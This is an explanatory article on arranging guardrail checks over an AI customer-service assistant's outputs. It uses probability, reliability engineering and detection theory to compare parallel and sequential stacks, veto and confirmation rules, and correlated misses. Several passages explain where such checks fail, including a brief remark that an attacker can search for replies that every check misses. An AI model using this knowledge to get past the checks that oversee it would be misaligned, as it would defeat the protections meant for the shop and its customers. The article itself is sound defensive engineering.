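# Layered checks on AI outputs: running them in parallel or in sequence, and combining code with model judgement

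## The checks and the ways to arrange them

Layered checking means putting an AI system's output through several tests before it takes effect. Each test, called a check, gate or guardrail, either passes or flags a reply the system has written or an action it has proposed. Some checks are a few lines of ordinary code, while others call a trained model to assess meaning. A system's checks, their order, and the rule that turns their results into a decision make up its stack. Whether the checks run in parallel or in sequence matters less than it seems to, though people who build a stack usually ask about it.

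### A refund assistant and its four checks

A shop might let a language model answer its customers. For each message, the model produces a structured record containing an order number, the text of a reply, and a refund amount, which is often zero. Unless a check stops them, the shop's software sends the reply and pays the refund. Software makers use similar examples in their documentation. OpenAI shows a customer-support agent with a guardrail that blocks requests for help with maths homework. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* puts two model-based checks in front of a customer-service bot, which answers a question about the return policy but declines to tell a joke about quantum gravity.

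Four checks stand between the record and the customer:

- The schema test confirms that the record has the right fields with the right types, so that the refund is a number and not the word "full".
- The refund limit tests whether the amount is at most 50 dollars.
- The card-number check searches the reply for sixteen digits in a row, with or without spaces.
- The policy judge is a second language model. It receives the record and the shop's written policy, and answers whether the reply keeps to the policy.

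The schema test, the refund limit and the card-number check are deterministic checks, written in ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input. The policy judge is a semantic check, in which a trained model judges what the output means. A small classifier with fixed weights may be as repeatable as code, but it is still semantic because its verdict comes from training rather than from a written rule.

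A code check gives the same result every time, but that result can be wrong. The refund limit is an exact rule because the code compares the amount itself, which is what the shop cares about. The card-number check is a proxy rule because the shop cares whether a reply discloses a card number, while the code looks for the usual sixteen-digit format. The check therefore misses an American Express number, which has fifteen digits, and flags a sixteen-digit parcel tracking number. Widening the pattern to include fifteen digits would catch the American Express number but also flag more tracking numbers.

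Whether a check is exact depends on the property the shop wants to enforce. The refund limit is an exact check that a single refund is at most 50 dollars. It is only a proxy for the total the shop ends up owing, because it doesn't catch five refunds of 40 dollars on the same order, or a reply with a 200-dollar promise in its text and 50 in its refund field.

The leaked American Express number is a miss, a harmful output that a check lets through. The blocked tracking number is a false alarm, a harmless output that a check flags. According to hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, teams treat false alarms as production bugs because the user sees the result. That page uses "guardrail" for fast checks that run before the reply reaches the user, and "evaluator" for slower tests that typically run afterwards and block nothing. A miss rate means little unless the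 harm is specified. The refund limit catches every single refund above 50 dollars, but it misses nearly everything if all kinds of bad output are counted, since it passes all leaked card numbers and all rude replies.

### Timing, combining rule and input

Choosing whether to run checks in parallel or in sequence involves three separate decisions: when the checks run, how their verdicts combine, and whether each check receives the same input.

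A parallel arrangement runs the checks at the same time on the same input. A sequential arrangement runs them one after another, so an earlier check can end the process or change what a later one receives. Most real stacks combine the two. In the refund example, the schema test has to come first because the refund limit check needs an amount to compare, and the remaining three checks can then run together. OpenAI's developer documentation also uses "parallel" for a guardrail that runs alongside the agent itself, rather than alongside another guardrail. It recommends this where low latency matters more than avoiding wasted work, and recommends a blocking guardrail where starting the agent is too costly or risky. For a sensitive action such as cancelling an order, it shows a run that pauses until a person approves. The refund checks likewise need to finish before the money is sent, because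 a later verdict cannot stop the payment.

The system also needs a rule for combining the checks' results. Under a veto rule, it blocks the output if any check flags it. Under a confirmation rule, it blocks the output only if a second check agrees with the first one's flag. The shop might use confirmation for the card-number check, so that a sixteen-digit number blocks a reply only if the policy judge agrees that it is a card number and not a tracking number. This lets through some harmless replies that a veto would block, but also replies with real card numbers that the judge fails to recognize.

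Medicine has long used both rules. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes a confirmation rule in HIV testing, where a highly specific test confirms the positives from a highly sensitive one. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) treat the rule as a logic gate. OR calls a patient positive if either test is positive, which is a veto rule if a positive counts as an objection, and AND requires both. Two yes-or-no verdicts allow sixteen possible gates. If each test does better than chance, only AND, OR and relying on a single test are worth considering, because any other gate does worse on one kind of error without doing better on the other. In the COVID-19 antibody studies they survey, timing and rule vary separately. The Slovenian study ran two tests in parallel and the one in Norrbotten County, Sweden, ran two in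 series, but both required two positives. A study of three South African communities also ran its tests in parallel but accepted either positive.

Two different kinds of sequence look the same on a diagram. In a sequential veto, an objection is final and a pass sends the output on to the next check. In a cascade, a pass is final, so a check that uses little compute can clear most outputs and send only the rest to one that uses more. If the second check then makes the final decision, the system blocks only what both checks object to, which makes it a confirmation rule. The card-number check followed by the policy judge can therefore catch more than either check alone, or less, depending on whether the first check's objections or its passes are final.

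The last choice is which text each check receives. Suppose the card-number check replaces the digits with asterisks instead of blocking the reply. If the policy judge runs after that check, it receives the cleaned text and passes it, but if the two run in parallel, it receives the original and flags the card number. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that when a check alters the input, parallel execution can produce race conditions, where the result depends on which operation finishes first, and the outcome can differ from a sequential run. NVIDIA recommends sequential mode for such checks.

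If no check alters anything, the decision doesn't depend on when each check runs. The table lists every pair of verdicts from the refund limit and the policy judge under a veto rule.

| Refund limit | Policy judge, if it runs | In parallel | In sequence, refund limit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | release; both checks run | release; both checks run |
| passes | objects | block; both checks run | block; both checks run |
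| objects | passes | block; both checks run | block; the judge never runs |
| objects | objects | block; both checks run | block; the judge never runs |

The parallel and sequential runs give the same decision in every row. Böttcher and colleagues reach the same result for error rates, finding that parallel and series testing have equal sensitivity and specificity under a given gate, and that series testing needs fewer tests. Their formulas assume that the tests err independently, but the match in the table holds case by case, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. The sequential run saves the cost of a model call whenever the refund limit check fails, while in the parallel run the customer doesn't wait for one check to finish before the next begins. The sequential log also lacks the judge's decisions for the last two rows, because the judge never ran.

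A language model that samples its answers may pass a reply on one run and reject it on the next, so with such a judge the two arrangements have the same error rates but may disagree on a particular reply. The table covers only cases where every check returns a verdict. When a check crashes or times out, the stack blocks the output if it fails closed and lets it through if it fails open.

### Series against harm, series against harmless traffic

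Much of the confusion comes from reliability engineering, where "series" and "parallel" have exact meanings that don't involve time. In Castanier's course notes, *Reliability Block Diagram*, a series system works only if all its components work, and a parallel system works if at least one does. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, from the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction: a series system fails when its first component fails, while a parallel, or redundant, system survives that failure.

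Whether the refund assistant's checks are in parallel or in series, in the engineer's terms, depends on which of their two jobs is meant. The first job is to stop harmful outputs. Under a veto rule a single objection is enough to block an output, so the stack fails at this job only when every check misses. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that every check misses. For this job the checks are redundant components in parallel, even if they run one after another. The second job is to deliver harmless replies. Every check has to pass the reply, so one false alarm is enough to stop it. For this job the checks are a series system, even if they all start at the same time.

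In an exercise with the same structure, Castanier asks students to identify the functions of a system and draw its diagram. The system has two safety valves, one behind the other on a pipe, which are normally open and close in an emergency. Either valve can shut off the flow, so the diagram for that function is parallel. Keeping the plant running requires both valves to stay open, so the diagram for that function is series, even though the pipework is the same. PTC's *Reliability Block Diagrams* says more generally that a diagram need not follow the physical connections, and that a system with several functions may need several diagrams. Lundteigen's *Reliability of Safety-Critical Systems* defines a diagram in terms of one specified function.

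Adding a fifth check under a veto rule can therefore lower the joint miss rate but never raise it, and can add false alarms but never remove any. A confirmation rule has the opposite effects. When two checks must agree to block a reply, a harmful reply gets through if either check misses it, and a harmless one gets through if either check passes it. The European Commission's *Multi-layered security screening* (2022), a notice about research on security checkpoints, makes a similar point that whether more layers give more security depends on their relative strengths and on how their results are combined.

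Redundancy also has to be counted separately for each harm, because only one of four checks may be able to catch a particular harm. The shop's refund limit, and perhaps its policy judge, can catch a 500-dollar refund. The pattern check and the judge can both catch a leaked card number. Only the judge can catch a reply that invents a lifetime guarantee.

### "Defence in depth" and "defence in series"

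Layered protection is known as defence in depth, originally a military term. In *Defense in Depth*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the term to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a longer study for the NRC, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) place the origin only "early in history" and say the purpose was to delay an enemy's advance.

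The nuclear history of "defense in depth" is better documented. The engineers of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, spoke of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a "last ditch" shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. In 1957, WASH-740, a government study of reactor accidents, called for multiple lines of defense. Wellock finds what seems to be the first use of "defense in depth" in 1958, about plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied the phrase to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. It never acquired a fixed meaning, and Drouin and colleagues report that the agency's own documents do not define it consistently. Their illustration contains two separate ideas. A ship with four engines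 is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, and less likely still if the engines are of different types.

The second idea is coupling, the tendency of two checks to miss the same cases. The correlation φ measures it and is 0 when the misses are uncorrelated. The psychologist James Reason made the idea familiar with his Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the model to methods for making AI systems safe and point out that ten methods that all fail under the same conditions protect no better than one.

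Computing adopted the phrase "defence in depth" and much of its ambiguity. The Center for Internet Security's *Defense-in-Depth* defines it as layered mechanisms and controls, with redundancy in case one fails. Hale's *Security in Depth* (2018) treats layered security as only one part of it. In his example of layering, which is similar to a stack of AI checks, a mail scanner, a firewall and the software on the user's own machine each scan the same email for malware. The products preferably come from different vendors, because their lists of known threats have different gaps. By Hale's distinction, the refund assistant's four checks are layered security, and defence in depth would also include a spending cap at the bank and staff who read the logs.

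*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) describes defence in depth in its older military sense, as a delay strategy in which no single defence has to hold because each one slows the attacker and alerts the defender. A check that runs in milliseconds barely delays an attacker, but it can still alert the defender if someone notices that one customer has set off the card-number check twenty times in an hour.

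"Defence in series" is not an established term, and neighbouring fields disagree about what "in series" means. In Moskowitz and Kang's insecurity-flow model, which *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) summarises, an attacker must get past every measure in series but only one of those in parallel, so any one measure in series can stop the attack. *Disease Progression and Serological Assay Performance in Heritage Breed Pigs* applies the opposite rule in veterinary diagnostics, where an animal tested "in series" counts as positive only if both tests are positive. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) calls controls sequential when each depends on the one before it, and parallel when they back each other up. The vendor Bosch AIShield uses the term for location, and in its *Series Deployment* the defence sits directly in front of the model and can block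 a request before it arrives. A shop that orders four checks "in series" could therefore get a system that blocks a refund if any one check objects, or one that blocks it only if all four do.

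## Probability theory: misses and false alarms in a stack

A stack's error rates depend on the error rates of its checks, the rule that combines their verdicts, and how often the checks err on the same outputs. A team can choose the rule and measure each check separately. It is harder to measure how often the checks err together, and most disagreements about layered checks are about this.

### Two checks that err independently

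Suppose the shop cares about only one harm, a reply that discloses a card number. Check A, the card-number pattern, misses 20% of such replies and flags 1% of harmless ones. Check B, the policy judge, misses 10% and flags 4%. These rates are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose also that the checks err independently within each group of replies, harmful and harmless. B then misses 10% of harmful replies whether or not A missed them, and flags 4% of harmless replies whether or not A flagged them. Across all replies, the verdicts of two useful checks still agree more often than chance, because both respond to the harm.

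Under a veto rule, the stack releases the 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of harmful replies that both checks miss. Both checks pass 0.99 × 0.96 = 95.04% of harmless replies, so the false alarm rate is 4.96%. Under a confirmation rule, the stack stops only the 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of harmful replies that both checks flag, so it releases 28%, but the false alarm rate falls to 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.04%.

The same reasoning covers any number of independent checks with miss rates p1, p2, …, pn and false alarm rates q1, q2, …, qn:

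- Veto: the stack misses p1·p2·…·pn and false-alarms on 1 − (1−q1)(1−q2)…(1−qn).
- Confirmation by all checks: the stack misses 1 − (1−p1)(1−p2)…(1−pn) and false-alarms on q1·q2·…·qn.

False alarms add up quickly under a veto. Ten checks that each flag 1% of harmless replies would together block 9.6% of them.

Percentages also hide how rare harm usually is. If 100 replies in 100,000 disclose a card number, the two checks sort the traffic like this:

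| Verdicts | Harmful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 72 | 40 |
| Only A flags | 8 | 959 |
| Only B flags | 18 | 3,956 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 94,945 |

A veto blocks the replies in the first three rows, 98 harmful and 4,955 harmless, so fewer than one blocked reply in fifty discloses anything. Confirmation blocks only the replies in the first row, most of which are harmful, but it releases 28 card numbers.

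In the middle rows, blocking the replies that only A flags stops 8 disclosures but also 959 harmless replies, or about 120 harmless replies per disclosure. For the replies that only B flags, the ratio is about 220. A shop willing to lose fewer than 120 harmless replies to stop one disclosure should use confirmation. Between 120 and 220 it should follow A alone, and above 220 it should use the veto. Following B alone is never the best choice here, although B misses fewer disclosures than A. If disclosures were ten times rarer, both ratios would be about ten times higher, so the right rule depends on the traffic as well as on the checks.

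### Coupling

Real checks rarely err independently. A reply that gives the first eight digits of a card number and promises the rest in the next message will probably get past both the pattern and the judge, because the reply doesn't contain a full number.

To include this, score a check 1 when it misses a harmful reply and 0 when it catches it. The joint miss rate is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. A score with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), and φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. This gives

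joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2)).

For A and B, the square root is 0.12. With φ = 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 6.8%, more than three times the 2% expected under independence. B misses 34% of the replies that A misses, compared with 10% under independence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safety training. They found that the defences they measured are not independent. They note that the formula is exact only when both checks see the same input, so it doesn't describe a stack in which an earlier check rewrites the text. They also note that φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For A and B the maximum is 0.67. At that value A misses everything B misses, so the joint miss rate is B's own 10% and A contributes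 nothing. Below the maximum, a positive φ reduces the benefit of a second check without removing it. A φ of 0.4 is more than halfway to the maximum, but adding A to B still cuts the misses from 10% to 6.8%.

False alarms can also be correlated across checks, separately from misses. For example, an order number formatted like a card number might trigger both checks. The next table shows error counts for the same 100,000 replies, first with independent checks and then with φ = 0.4 for both misses and false alarms.

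| Rule | Harmful released, φ = 0 | Harmless blocked, φ = 0 | Harmful released, φ = 0.4 | Harmless blocked, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 2 | 4,955 | 6.8 | 4,176 |
| Confirmation | 28 | 40 | 23.2 | 819 |

Coupling makes two checks behave more like one, so the two rules give more similar results. It hurts each rule most on the error that rule is meant to prevent. With coupling, the veto lets through more than three times as many disclosures, and confirmation blocks about twenty times as many harmless replies. Teams that add a confirming check to get rid of false alarms should therefore look at coupling among harmless outputs, which can't be measured with a set of test attacks.

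### Why separately built checks fail together

It seems natural to expect two checks to fail independently if different people built them without communicating. Software engineers hoped for the same from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this fails. Take a large population of programmers, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program gives a wrong answer on input x. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability p, the average of θ. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

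joint failure rate = p² + the variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together with probability greater than p², even though they were chosen independently. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. In one condition each coin shows tails with probability 0.4, and in the other with probability 0.6. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, but both show tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if the results were independent.

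The argument carries over to checks if the population is all the checks a team might have built and the inputs are harmful replies. Suppose a quarter of these replies are hard to detect, and any check misses 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the rest. Each check then misses 30% overall. Two checks jointly miss 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 21%, but if their misses were independent, they would jointly miss only 9%. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.57, even though the builders had no contact with each other.

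Each added check helps less than the one before. Under a veto, n such checks jointly miss the average of θⁿ, which falls towards the share of cases that every check is certain to miss. Majority voting stops improving sooner, because on any input where more than half the population fails, each added pair of versions makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they assumed several distributions. Under one, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five versions reduces that rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independent failures would give a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Under another of the distributions, adding versions beyond seven makes the system worse.

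Their result is an average over programs drawn at random. Two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs, and a team can try to make that happen. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built with different methods and showed that this lowers the chance of several versions failing at once. *Testing diverse programs* gives the chance that both programs contain a particular fault as s² if the two teams are equally prone to it, and sA·sB if they aren't.

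With two difficulty functions, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose the pattern misses 90% of one quarter of the disclosures, those that spell the digits out in words, and 10% of the rest. The judge misses 90% of a different quarter, where the number is deep in a very long reply, and 10% of the rest. Each check still misses 30%, but jointly they miss 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 5%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. The best theoretical reason to pair code with a model is that disclosures that are hard for one to catch are not necessarily hard for the other.

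A team can also vary the input instead of the check. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran faulty programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. The chance that the second run also failed ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Asking the same judge about a reworded reply might therefore help a lot with some misses and hardly at all with others.

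### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote the same program from one specification and were told not to discuss it. The program reads simulated radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

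Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the programs failed independently, the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list would lead us to expect about 127 cases on which two or more failed. There were 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the excess. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Their counts for individual pairs show how φ behaves when failures are rare. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 more, so it would have caught nothing as a backup for version 8. The φ for this pair is only 0.59, the highest value their differing failure rates allow. Versions 3 and 20 have a φ of just 0.22, but they failed together on 325 cases, where independence predicts about two. When both failure rates are small, their product is tiny, and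 the φ term makes up nearly all of the joint failure probability. A small φ is therefore more of a concern for a team with very good checks than for a team with poor ones.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification caused neither mistake, and programs from different universities shared faults. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

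Knight and Leveson state most of their experiment's limits. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and they don't know whether the result extends to other problems. They also don't claim that N-version programming never works, only that it may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the method attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they say that some critics had described it inaccurately.

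Knight and Leveson counted a version as failed if any of its 241 results was wrong, including intermediate ones. Two versions could therefore fail on the same case with different wrong answers, and comparing them would expose the disagreement. Checks that only pass or flag lack this protection. If two of them miss the same harmful reply, both pass it, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error.

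There is little evidence from working systems. Littlewood and colleagues know of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a safety-critical system with diverse versions. They call this a weak indication, since nobody knows how those systems would have done with one version. Airbus used diverse software in several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program from one specification, now that language models write programs cheaply.

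A team is better off measuring its joint miss rate than multiplying the miss rates of its individual checks, but measuring takes more harmful cases than people tend to expect. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. By the same formula, a shop would need about 230 disclosures with no joint miss to be equally confident of a rate below 2%, which is feasible. For the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence.

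### One strong check or several weak ones

Dung and Mai illustrate the risk of shared failures with ten safety mechanisms that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the second case, a single mechanism with a 1% failure rate would fail one-tenth as often as the ten combined.

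OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that one highly secure layer can be a better use of a limited budget than several weaker ones, partly because failures can be coupled across layers. OscarD adds that a capable attacker may get through any number of layers below a certain strength with little extra effort, and that each added layer makes the whole system harder to reason about. OscarD also grants that improving a single layer brings diminishing returns, and that even a carefully tested layer may have a flaw nobody has thought of.

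By the coupling formula, two checks that each miss 30% will jointly miss 0.09 + 0.21φ under a veto. This is better than a single check that misses 10% only if the coupling φ is below about 0.05. If the same quarter of cases is hard for all the weak checks, as in the earlier example, it takes nine of them to bring the joint miss rate down to 9.7%. If each also flags 1% of harmless replies independently, those nine block 8.6% of the harmless traffic.

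OscarD is right about several weak checks of the same kind, such as three judges with similar prompts, but the argument is much weaker for checks with different blind spots. When the pattern and the judge each miss 30% but tend to miss different replies, together they miss 5%, half as many as the strong check. An attacker who searches for replies that every check misses can change this comparison by raising the coupling between their misses well above its value on ordinary traffic.

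A commenter named zeshen objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one sometimes fails, rather than choosing between many poor barriers and one good one. OscarD answered that limited resources force the choice anyway. Each description fits some teams. A team with the budget for one project has to choose, and given the figure of 0.05, the strong check is the better choice unless the weak ones are really different. A team that already runs the strong check is only deciding whether to add another, which has a much lower standard to meet. If the strong check misses 10%, adding one that misses 30%, with a φ of 0.2 between them, cuts the joint miss rate to about 5.7%.

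### Parallel and tandem networks of detectors

So far the timing of the checks has made no difference, because no check used another's verdict. Engineers who connect radar and sonar sensors have studied what happens when a later detector uses an earlier one's verdict. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews the theory.

Each sensor makes its own noisy observation and, in the basic case, sends a single bit, "signal" or "no signal". In the parallel network, all sensors send their bits to a fusion centre, which decides from the bits alone. In the serial or tandem network, each sensor combines its own observation with the bit it receives and passes a new bit to the next, and the last sensor's bit is the decision. The refund assistant's sequential veto runs its checks in order but is not a full tandem, because a check that runs after a pass uses the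 same threshold it would have used alone.

For two detectors, the best tandem network does at least as well as the best parallel network. *Optimal Serial Distributed Decision Fusion*, by Viswanathan, Thomopoulos and Tumuluri, gives this result for the usual aim of catching as much as possible at a fixed false alarm rate. The proof in Viswanathan and Varshney's review converts the best parallel network into a tandem. The first detector sends its bit to the second, which forms its own bit as before and then applies the fusion centre's rule to both bits. This tandem makes exactly the same decisions as the parallel network, so the best tandem cannot be worse.

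Running the checks in sequence can do better than running them in parallel, because the second check can set its threshold according to the first one's result. Suppose the policy judge returns a score and the shop chooses the cut-off. A strict cut-off misses 5% of bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, the normal one misses 10% and wrongly flags 4%, and a lenient one misses 30% and wrongly flags 0.5%. The judge uses the strict cut-off when the card-number pattern has flagged a reply and the lenient one when it has not, and the judge's verdict is final. The pattern flags 80% of bad replies and 1% of good ones. If the checks err independently at each cut-off, the stack misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of bad replies and wrongly flags 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.6% of good ones. The judge alone at its normal cut-off has the same miss rate and almost seven times the false alarms. With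 one fixed cut-off and the same pattern, no parallel rule that misses at most 10% has a false-alarm rate below 1.5%.

This advantage comes from the one-bit limit, which made sense for sensors that had to restrict how much they sent by radio. Checks that run on the same servers can send whole scores. If the judge reports its score and the combining code then picks the cut-off using the pattern's result, the checks can run in parallel and reach the same decisions as they would in sequence. It is therefore better to combine scores where they exist, before rounding them to pass or flag.

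With many detectors the ranking reverses. Papastavrou and Athans (1992), in *Distributed detection by a large team of sensors in tandem*, analysed a chain of N decision makers, each adding an observation and passing on one bit. Viswanathan and Varshney cite their work among the proofs that the parallel network is better once N is large enough. In a parallel network the error probability falls exponentially as detectors are added. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win proved in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008) that this also holds for any tree of detectors with a limited number of levels, but remarked that it does not seem to hold for a tandem. Their next paper on the subject, listed in the references of *A Context-Aware CEO Problem* (2023), is titled *On the subexponential decay of detection error probabilities in long tandems*.

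A long chain of detectors wastes evidence because most late observations have no effect. The bit that reaches a late detector already sums up many observations and is usually right, so the detector should overrule it only when its own observation is extreme. A fusion centre, by contrast, receives all N bits and can weigh them against each other.

Few theoretical results cover the range between two detectors and very many. Viswanathan and Varshney report that nobody knew how many detectors it takes for a parallel network to outperform a chain, and that there was no general result on how to order unequal detectors in a chain. Putting the better ones last is not always optimal, though it seems sensible. For given detectors, the fusion centre's best rule is a weighted vote, with weights that depend on each detector's error rates. With many detectors, neither a pure veto nor a pure confirmation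 rule is optimal. The number of rules in which an extra objection never turns a block into a release grows from 168 with four checks to 7,581 with five.

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the observations are independent given whether the signal is present. Output checks violate that assumption more than radar stations do, because they all read the same reply and face the same difficulties in it. Viswanathan and Varshney note that the best solution for dependent observations is generally intractable, so a team cannot look up the right network for dependent checks. The theory also assumes that error distributions are known and thresholds are tuned jointly, whereas teams usually tune each check separately.

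The two-detector argument applies most safely to AI checks. Its proof only copies one network inside another, so it also holds for coupled checks, as long as they see the same input as before. The result on long chains is less certain outside its assumptions, but the information loss it describes is easy to find in software. If five model reviewers work in a row and each is told only that the previous one approved, the last one decides from its own reading of the reply and one bit about the other four. Keeping all five verdicts, or better all five scores, and combining them at the end avoids that loss.

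## Cost, delay and failure: the arithmetic and the software

If every check reads the same text at a fixed threshold, a stack makes the same decisions whether its checks run in sequence or in parallel. The choice still affects how much computing the shop pays for, how long its customers wait, and what happens to their replies when a check breaks.

### The expected cost of a sequence

Under a sequential veto, the first check always runs, the second runs only if the output passes the first, and the third only if it passes both. If the checks cost c1, c2 and c3, the expected cost per output is

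c1 + q1·c2 + q1·q2·c3.

Here q is a chance of passing, not a false alarm rate. The chance that an output passes the first check is q1, and the chance that it passes the second after passing the first is q2. Each check uses an amount of money or machine time, written c1, c2 and c3. If all three run to completion in parallel, they use c1 + c2 + c3 in total, whatever their verdicts.

The formula comes from factory inspection, where an item goes through a series of tests until it fails one. *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (Grieshop, 1972) credits it to a 1959 paper by Price, who proposed finding the cheapest order by calculating the cost of every possible one. Ten tests have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Mitten then proved that dividing each test's cost by its chance of rejecting an item, and running the tests from the smallest ratio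 to the largest, gives the cheapest order. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field, credits this rule to *Some Reliability Fault-Testing Models* (Butterworth, 1972), but by Grieshop's account Mitten had already proved it.

The ratio of a check's running time per output to the fraction of outputs it blocks is the average checking time per blocked output. For example, a check that takes 20 ms per output and blocks 1% of outputs takes 2,000 ms on average for each output it blocks.

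*Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) proves the rule by swapping adjacent checks. Running check A and then check B costs cA + qA·cB, and the opposite order costs cB + qB·cA. A should go first if cA(1 − qB) is less than cB(1 − qA), which is true exactly when A has the smaller ratio. If the checks pass and block independently, the swap doesn't affect the checks before or after the pair, so a team can keep swapping adjacent checks until the whole sequence is in the best order.

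They also simulated 500 pipelines of 50 filters each. Sorting by cost alone was always somewhat worse than sorting by the ratio. Sorting by pass rate alone was erratic and occasionally very expensive, because it could run a costly filter on the whole population.

The proof holds only if the tests are independent. Ünlüyurt reports that with dependent tests the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of tests grows. This hardly matters for four checks, which have 24 possible orderings, or six if the schema test must come first. The shop can run all four checks on a sample of its traffic, record the verdicts, and add up what each ordering would have cost.

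### Checks that block and checks that clear

Engineers often advise running the fastest checks first, which is usually but not always right under the ratio rule. A 1 ms pattern check that blocks one output in 10,000 takes 10,000 ms per block, while a 20 ms classifier that blocks 1% takes 2,000 ms per block, so the classifier should run first. But this order saves less than a hundredth of a millisecond per output, because nearly every output goes through both checks in either order.

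The filters that Paranjape and colleagues simulated rejected 30% of items on average, a rate at which order matters a great deal. It matters much less for a customer-service assistant, whose replies are mostly harmless. If a code check blocks 0.5% of 100,000 replies, the policy judge still has to check 99,500. Under a veto rule, the first check can reduce the cost of later checks by at most the share of outputs it blocks.

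Large savings require a cheap check that can clear an output and end the process. On harmless traffic, passes are far more common than objections, so a check whose pass is final ends the process far more often than one whose objection is final. For systems where one positive result (here, a pass) settles the question, Ünlüyurt's matching rule is to divide each test's cost by its chance of a positive result and again start with the smallest ratio.

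A classifier that runs before the judge can either block replies or clear them. Suppose the classifier takes 20 ms and the judge takes 600 ms. If the classifier blocks 0.5% of replies and sends the rest to the judge, the average delay is 20 + 0.995 × 600 = 617 ms, which is 17 ms more than the judge alone. If it instead clears 90% of replies and sends the rest to the judge, the average is 20 + 0.1 × 600 = 80 ms.

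The drawback of letting the classifier clear outputs is that its misses are final, as under any confirmation rule. If the classifier and the judge each independently miss 10% of card-number disclosures, the cascade releases 19 of every 100 disclosures, compared with 10 for the judge alone and one for the blocking version.

Code can also clear outputs, and an exact rule can do so without adding misses. If the refund is zero and the reply matches, character for character, a text the shop has already approved, the policy judge doesn't need to review it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tests a system whose code checks trace where the data behind an agent's action came from. The code settles most decisions in under 10 ms per task, and the judge, which takes 1.2 seconds a call, reviews only 3.1% of them. The checks add an average of 0.073 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds when the judge reviews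 every action. These are benchmark figures, so a shop with different traffic would save a different amount of time.

### Waiting time and machine time

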